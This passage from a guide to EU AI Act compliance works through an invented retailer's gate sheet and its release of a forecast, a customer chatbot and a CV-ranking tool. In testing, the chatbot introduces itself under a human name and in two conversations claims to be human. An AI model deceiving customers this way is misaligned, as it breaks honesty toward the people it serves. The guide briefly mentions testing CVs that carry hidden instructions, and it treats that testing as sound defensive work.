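Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system released before its deadline only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

The amending law is not quite consistent about how much a system may change. Its recital 39 protects further sales of the same system as long as the design "remains unchanged", which could exclude even a security patch, but then states that a *significant* change triggers the full rules. The article refers only to significant changes, and it takes precedence over the recital. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a new intended purpose would probably count too. A provider of an older system may have no original assessment that lists planned changes, so it may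 be unable to rely on such a plan to keep updating the product.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline is better read as a limit on the concession for older systems, because it appears in the paragraph about them. A supplier that first releases a benefits tool in 2029 should therefore expect to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley, however, presents the date as an extended deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

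A company with a CV tool nearly ready in 2027 could therefore gain from releasing it in November. The company would avoid the cost of an assessment and could sell the tool for years, and employers would get a useful product sooner. This is lawful, and it is reasonable if the system is well tested and its design will stay the same.

The advantage is smaller for software that changes often. If adding compliance later costs *k* times as much as building it in, and *p* is the chance that a significant change will make it necessary, early release saves money on average only when *p* × *k* is less than 1. For example, if compliance costs 1.5 times as much later, *p* must be below about 67%. The chance is probably higher than that for a tool built on a hosted language model, because suppliers retire old models and the replacement may well count as a significant change. The provider would then have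 to produce a technical file for a system whose design choices nobody recorded, possibly while sales are suspended.

The concession also gives a provider a reason not to fix an old system. If retraining a biased CV tool would bring it under the full rules, leaving the bias in place is cheaper unless an applicant sues under equality law.

A company that builds to the future rules now will have to redo some of the work, because most of the standards are unfinished. But risk assessment, honest test results, logs and a way to stop the system will be useful whatever the final standards require. The company can do those first and format the technical file once the standards are ready. It can release its CV tool before December 2027 if the tool passes the company's own high-risk criteria early. The later legal deadline is a poor reason to use the tool on applicants if it would fail those criteria.

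## The full set of criteria, applied to three systems

The gate sheet below has one row for each criterion. The approver is whoever accepts the evidence in that row. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Before the applicable date, the high-risk rows block a release only as company policy.

| Criterion | Tier | Evidence | Approver | If it fails | Legal status |
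|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | All | Entry with a named owner | Product owner | Blocking | Company choice |
| Tier and intended purpose | All | Classification record | Product owner; lawyer above minimal-risk | Blocking | Company choice |
| No prohibited practice | All | An answer for each practice | Product owner; lawyer if in doubt | Blocking | Now |
| Safeguards against intimate and child abuse material | Any image, video or audio generator | Refusal tests; reporting channel | Lawyer and security tester | Blocking | Now |
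| AI literacy | All | Dated guidance; list of recipients | Product owner | Blocking | Now |
| Lawful use of personal data | Any that uses it | Data protection check; impact assessment if required | Data protection officer | Blocking | Now |
| Sensitive data in bias tests | Any that uses it | Article 4a answers; access and deletion records | Data protection officer | Blocking | Now |
| No unlawful discrimination | Any that influences decisions about people | Results by group; reasons for differences | Lawyer | Blocking | Now; thresholds are company choice |
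| Security | All | Access review; attack tests | Security | Blocking if serious, otherwise conditional | Now for personal data; otherwise mostly company choice |
| Quality on real tasks | All except high-risk | Comparison with current method | Product owner | Conditional | Company choice |
| Supplier's terms | Any with bought parts | Terms that allow this use; model documents | Lawyer | Blocking | Contract; company choice |
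| AI notice | Transparency, provider | Tests on every channel and in every language | Notice tester | Blocking | Now |
| Marks on generated content | Transparency, provider | Detection tests on delivered files | Marking tester | Blocking for untouched output, otherwise conditional | Now; pass marks are company choice |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Transparency, deployer | Photographs or screen recordings | Notice tester | Blocking | Now |
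| Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text | Transparency, deployer | Published version; editor's review | Label tester or editor | Blocking | Now |
| Exemption and registration | Exempted | Assessment; database entry | Lawyer outside the project | Blocking | 2 December 2027 |
| Acceptable risks | High-risk, provider | Risk register with limits and acceptances | Senior executive | Blocking | High-risk dates; limits are company choice |
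| Suitable data | High-risk, provider | Record for each dataset | Independent reviewer | Blocking, or conditional if the provider excludes the affected use | High-risk dates |
| Test thresholds | High-risk, provider | Dated plan; results with confidence bounds | Independent reviewer | Blocking | High-risk dates; levels are company choice |
| Resistance to faults and attacks | High-risk, provider | Fault and attack tests | Security | Blocking | High-risk dates |
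| Logs | High-risk, provider | Reconstructed decisions | Independent reviewer | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Human oversight | High-risk, provider | Tests of reviewers and system together | Independent reviewer | Blocking | High-risk dates; test method is company choice |
| Technical file | High-risk, provider | File that matches this version | Independent reviewer | Blocking | High-risk dates |
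| Instructions for use | High-risk, provider | Text compared with test reports | Independent reviewer | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Quality management system | High-risk, provider | 13 procedures with recent records | Compliance | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Supplier's help | High-risk, provider | Written agreement | Lawyer | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Conformity assessment | High-risk, provider | Internal report or certificate | Assessor with no stake in the launch | Blocking | High-risk dates |
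| Declaration, CE marking, contact details, accessibility | High-risk, provider | Signed declaration; screenshots | Senior executive | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Registration of the system | High-risk under Annex III, provider | Entry in EU database or national register | Lawyer | Blocking | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | High-risk, provider | Plan; test export; drill | Compliance | Blocking | High-risk dates |
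| Ten-year archive | High-risk, provider | Named owner; test retrieval | Compliance | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Correct use and input data | High-risk, deployer | Comparison with the instructions | Head of department | Blocking, or conditional if the deployer excludes the affected cases | High-risk dates |
| Competent overseers | High-risk, deployer | Training records; staffing calculation | Head of department | Blocking | High-risk dates |
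| Notices to workers and people concerned | High-risk, deployer | Final notices | Lawyer | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Access to logs for at least six months | High-risk, deployer | Test export | Head of department | Blocking | High-risk dates |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | High-risk; deployers that Article 27 covers | Assessment; proof of notification | Lawyer | Blocking | 2 December 2027 |
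| Registration of use | High-risk under Annex III; public authorities | Database entry | Lawyer | Blocking | 2 December 2027 |
| Ability to stop | All | Named person; timed drill for high-risk | Product owner | Blocking | High-risk dates for high-risk; otherwise company choice |
| Limits on a waiver | Any conditional release | Signed waiver with an end date | Whoever approves the release | Blocking | Company choice |
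| Approval of one version | All | Signature; hashes or supplier's version name | Product owner, senior executive or head of department, by tier | Blocking | Company choice |

Suppose a retailer with shops in several EU countries plans to release three systems in January 2027. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

### The warehouse demand forecast

The retailer's data team built a system that predicts how many units of each product each warehouse will need. It learns from past sales, so it is AI, but Annex III does not list its use and Article 50 does not cover its output. It is therefore minimal-risk, and only eight rows of the sheet apply.

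The closest comparison in the European Commission's draft employment examples is a courier company's system that tracks parcels and warns an employee when a parcel takes the wrong route. The Commission places that system outside Annex III because any monitoring of workers is incidental. Using the forecast to assign shifts by workers' punctuality or ratings would make it high-risk, so the classification record states that the forecast predicts quantities of goods and uses no data about individual workers.

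In a test on 12 past weeks, the forecast is wrong by 14% on average, compared with 19% for the planners' current method. The forecast passes the quality checks. The security check finds that the forecast's account can also read the staff rota. IT removes that access the same morning, and the planners receive a page on when the forecast tends to be wrong.

The head of supply planning signs off that afternoon, on the one condition that the classification record is reopened if the forecast is connected to any staff data. A committee review would have taken a week longer and probably found no other issues.

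### The customer-service chatbot

The retailer has built a chatbot on a language model it bought, to answer questions about orders and returns. It offers the chatbot under its own name, which makes it the provider as well as the deployer. The chatbot interacts with people and generates text, so it is in the transparency tier. It makes no decisions in any Annex III area.

Testers hold 240 conversations, 20 in each of three languages on each of four channels: the website, the app, the phone line and a messaging service. They ask in every conversation whether they are talking to a person. The website and the app pass. On the phone line, callers who press zero to skip the menu also skip the AI notice. On the messaging service, the Polish version introduces itself as "Marta from customer service", and in two conversations it claims to be human.

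Either failure alone blocks the release on every channel because the retailer has decided to launch them together, though it could lawfully have released the website version first.

The team moves the notice from the phone menu into the chatbot's first sentence and drops the name Marta. It also adds a fixed answer for customers who ask whether they are talking to a person. Because these changes affect a prompt that all channels share, the testers repeat all 240 conversations rather than only the failed ones. All of them pass this time, and the release is nine days late.

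Even with no failures in 240 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 1.25%. If 600 customers a month ask whether the chatbot is human, it could wrongly tell seven of them that it is. The retailer therefore has software check every reply to that question before the customer sees it.

The chatbot's replies are limited to 120 words, below the length at which the Code of Practice requires a watermark. The retailer has not signed the Code, so it records this in its gap analysis. Article 50(2) has no minimum length, so an authority could ask why short replies carry no mark. The retailer would answer that reliably marking such short text is not yet technically feasible.

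The chatbot also fails one conditional criterion because it gives the wrong deadline in answer to 9 of 300 questions about returns. The AI Act sets no accuracy level for such a chatbot, but Article 2(9), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves EU consumer protection law in place. Outside the EU, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

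The head of customer service signs, with the notice tester's agreement. For the first 60 days, the chatbot must link to the returns page instead of stating a deadline. It may not issue refunds or change orders. If its answers about returns have not improved by day 60, the team keeps the link and drops the feature.

### The CV-ranking tool

The third system uses the same language model to score applications for shop jobs. The retailer's own developers built the system and its recruiters will use it, so the retailer is again both provider and deployer. The system is high-risk under Annex III because it evaluates job candidates.

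The head of recruitment argues for an exemption because a recruiter always makes the final decision. But the tool profiles applicants by judging their experience and likely performance, so no exemption is available. The retailer could have claimed an exemption for a simpler tool. The Commission's examples include one that checks whether an applicant holds a professional licence and one that schedules interviews.

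The tool gives each application a score and highlights the passages in the CV that influenced the score. It doesn't write summaries, so the retailer has no generated text to mark.

For the fairness test, the retailer uses past applications it may still lawfully keep. It divides them into two samples, each with 2,400 men and 2,400 women, and the developers see neither. The test plan requires the lower confidence bound on the ratio between the groups' selection rates to be at least 0.80.

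| Invented result | Selection rates | Ratio | Lower bound at 95% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, first version | 18.5% and 25% | 0.74 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Women and men, corrected version | 24% and 25% | 0.96 | 0.88 | Pass |
| Over 55 and younger, corrected version | 23% and 24.6% | 0.93 | 0.78 | Unclear |

The release stops after the first result. The developers change one feature at a time in pairs of CVs and trace the gap to a phrase in the prompt that told the model to reward "steady career progression". The phrase lowered the scores of people who had worked part-time or taken a break, more of whom were women. The developers replace it with five requirements that shop managers can justify, such as experience with customers, and then test the corrected version on the second sample.

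The retailer's lawyer worries that a rejected applicant could use the failed test in court, but deleting the test report would be worse. The report shows that the retailer found and corrected the problem before the tool affected anyone, and without it the retailer could not explain why the prompt changed.

The result for older applicants is unclear because the second sample includes only 300 of them. The plan allows one further sample of 600, which the retailer will analyse together with the first at a stricter 97.5% confidence level. If the selection rates stay the same, the lower bound will be about 0.82 and the tool will pass. The retailer receives 750 applications a year from people over 55, so collecting the sample will take nearly ten months. The model version must stay the same throughout, and the supplier has agreed to keep it available until the end of 2027.

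The other evidence includes a risk register and logs from which a reviewer reconstructed 20 decisions. It also includes a test of 150 CVs with hidden instructions, none of which moved an applicant across the cut-off. The supplier's terms allow recruitment uses if a person reviews each decision.

The operations director signs rather than the head of recruitment, who owns the tool and wants it before the spring hiring season. The lawyer, the security and data protection officers and an outside tester all agree to a limited release on these conditions:

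1. Recruiters read every application and record a decision before they see the score.
2. The tool may then suggest a second look at someone the recruiter rejected, but it may not suggest rejecting anyone.
3. The retailer compares the second looks by sex and age every three months, because they could favour one group too.
4. The model version and prompt stay fixed.
5. The approval ends on 30 November 2027, and the scores then disappear unless the result for older applicants has passed.

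This removes most of the commercial benefit for now. Reading 12,000 applications a year at three minutes each takes 600 hours, which is the work the tool was meant to save. The retailer could have waited until November instead, but a limited release gives it real applications to test on, and some wrongly rejected applicants get a second chance.

### What the law requires of the CV tool, now and later

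The AI Act requires little of this tool in January 2027. Data protection and equality law already require a good deal.

| Subject | Binding in January 2027 | Added on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No prohibited practice; AI literacy | All the high-risk rows for an Annex III provider and deployer, except those for public authorities and Article 27 |
| Personal data | Legal basis; privacy notice; impact assessment; contract with the model supplier; limits on solely automated decisions | Documented data governance; logs for at least six months |
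| Discrimination | No direct or unjustified indirect discrimination; reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants | Bias checks on the data; risk register; thresholds set in advance |
| Recruiters' role | A real decision by a person, if the retailer wants to stay outside the limits on automated decisions | Design for effective oversight; trained overseers with authority |
| Information for people | Privacy notice to applicants; any consultation of staff that national law requires | Notice to applicants that a high-risk system assesses them; notice to affected workers and their representatives |
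| Before release | No approval or registration under the AI Act | Technical file, quality system, internal conformity assessment, declaration, CE marking and registration |

The test results matter because, under EU equality law, an employer must prove that there was no discrimination once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant has no general right to see the successful candidate's file, but that refusing to disclose anything can count against the employer. A retailer that never compared its selection rates would find it hard to defend itself.

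If the retailer also wants to test by ethnic origin, it can already use Article 4a. Recital 9, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest". Data protection law allows the use of sensitive data on that ground.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI. In some countries the retailer may need its works council's agreement before January, so its lawyer checks the rules in each country where the tool will run.

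Strictly speaking, the December 2027 deadline might add no requirements for this tool, because the retailer puts it into service before then. But the supplier will keep the model only until the end of that year, and replacing it could well be a significant change that brings in the high-risk rules. Moving from second looks to full ranking after the deadline would probably also be a significant change.

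The retailer therefore plans to meet the high-risk criteria by 30 November. The sample of older applicants will not be complete until mid-November, which leaves about two weeks for the final assessment. The quality system, the supplier's written agreement and the rest of the technical file have to be ready by October.

### An office assistant that managers start using for hiring

In March 2027 the retailer learns that some shop managers have been pasting CVs into its general office assistant and asking it whom to interview. The retailer bought the assistant for writing and searching documents, and its own rules exclude using it for hiring. In a survey, 38 of its 210 shop managers admit to using it this way (these figures are also invented).

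From December 2027, the retailer will become the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the assistant's purpose in a way that makes the assistant high-risk. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A single manager who ignores a clear rule seems to be misusing the assistant, whereas a head office that circulates a prompt for ranking applicants has changed the assistant's purpose.

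The retailer falls between these cases, and the Act does not specify when tolerating misuse becomes a change of purpose. The retailer could argue that its written rules still exclude hiring. That argument gets weaker the longer it knows about the practice and does nothing, because the managers act for the company and the company benefits. The safest course is to set a short deadline, such as seven days from when it found out, to stop the use or put it through the high-risk gate.

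A reminder won't be enough to stop this, since managers evidently want help with applications. The retailer can block CV uploads and offer a tool that only copies facts from CVs into a searchable database. The Commission's draft would exempt such a tool. The retailer also has to be careful about how it checks compliance, because software that uses AI to read employees' prompts and flag rule-breakers could itself be a high-risk system for monitoring workers. It would be enough to count blocked uploads per region, without names.

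The applicants whom the managers have rejected already have rights, and equality law covers those decisions now. Waiting for the high-risk rules would not help these applicants. The retailer should identify the vacancies involved, have someone reread the applications without the assistant, and check whether the managers sent personal data to a supplier that had no permission to process it.

If many customers use the assistant for hiring, its supplier can no longer treat that use as a rare accident. The supplier should either prevent it or prepare to support it, and its sales material must match that choice.

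### An agent with new tools after release

By June the chatbot is working well, and the retailer wants it to take actions, not just answer questions. At release it had two tools, one that looks up orders and one that searches the help pages. The team proposes three more, which would issue refunds, change delivery addresses and email couriers. The model and the code that runs it would stay the same.

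The Act's concept of a substantial modification is little help here, because Article 3(23) defines it by reference to the high-risk requirements and the purpose the provider assessed, and the chatbot was never subject to either. Legally, the retailer could add all three tools without a new conformity assessment. But the chatbot was approved as one that could not spend money, and one condition of that approval expressly ruled out refunds and changes to orders. The full gate for the transparency tier therefore applies again.

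The most serious fault comes from combining tools, so testing each new tool alone would miss it. A fraudster could ask the chatbot to send a parcel to a new address and then claim a refund because it never arrived, though each request is reasonable alone. The retailer blocks refunds for 30 days after any change of address and caps automatic refunds at €50. Five tools can form ten pairs, compared with one pair for two tools, and the retailer has testers try all ten as well as longer sequences.

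The chatbot also contacts people who never opened a chat window, through the email tool. The first email to each courier therefore has to include the AI notice, and the notice tester has to check it there.

For other agents, a new tool can change the risk tier. Suppose the retailer also runs an agent that schedules job interviews by comparing calendars, which the Commission's draft would exempt. Someone then gives it permission to read the CV tool's scores so that the highest-scoring candidates get the earliest appointments. The agent's code has not changed, but it is now part of a high-risk recruitment system because it treats applicants differently according to a profile.

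The approved version should therefore include a list of the agent's tools and permissions, protected by a hash like the prompt. The list has to be closed, because if an agent can discover tools on a connected service, the company that runs that service can add one that no one at the retailer has approved.

The provider of a high-risk agent can plan for some new tools in advance. Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions to describe any changes the provider settled on at the initial conformity assessment. An assessor can test a plan such as "may read calendars from these three products", but not "may use any tool the customer connects", because that could include tools that do not yet exist. A customer that connects a tool outside the plan may be making a substantial modification, and so may become the provider.
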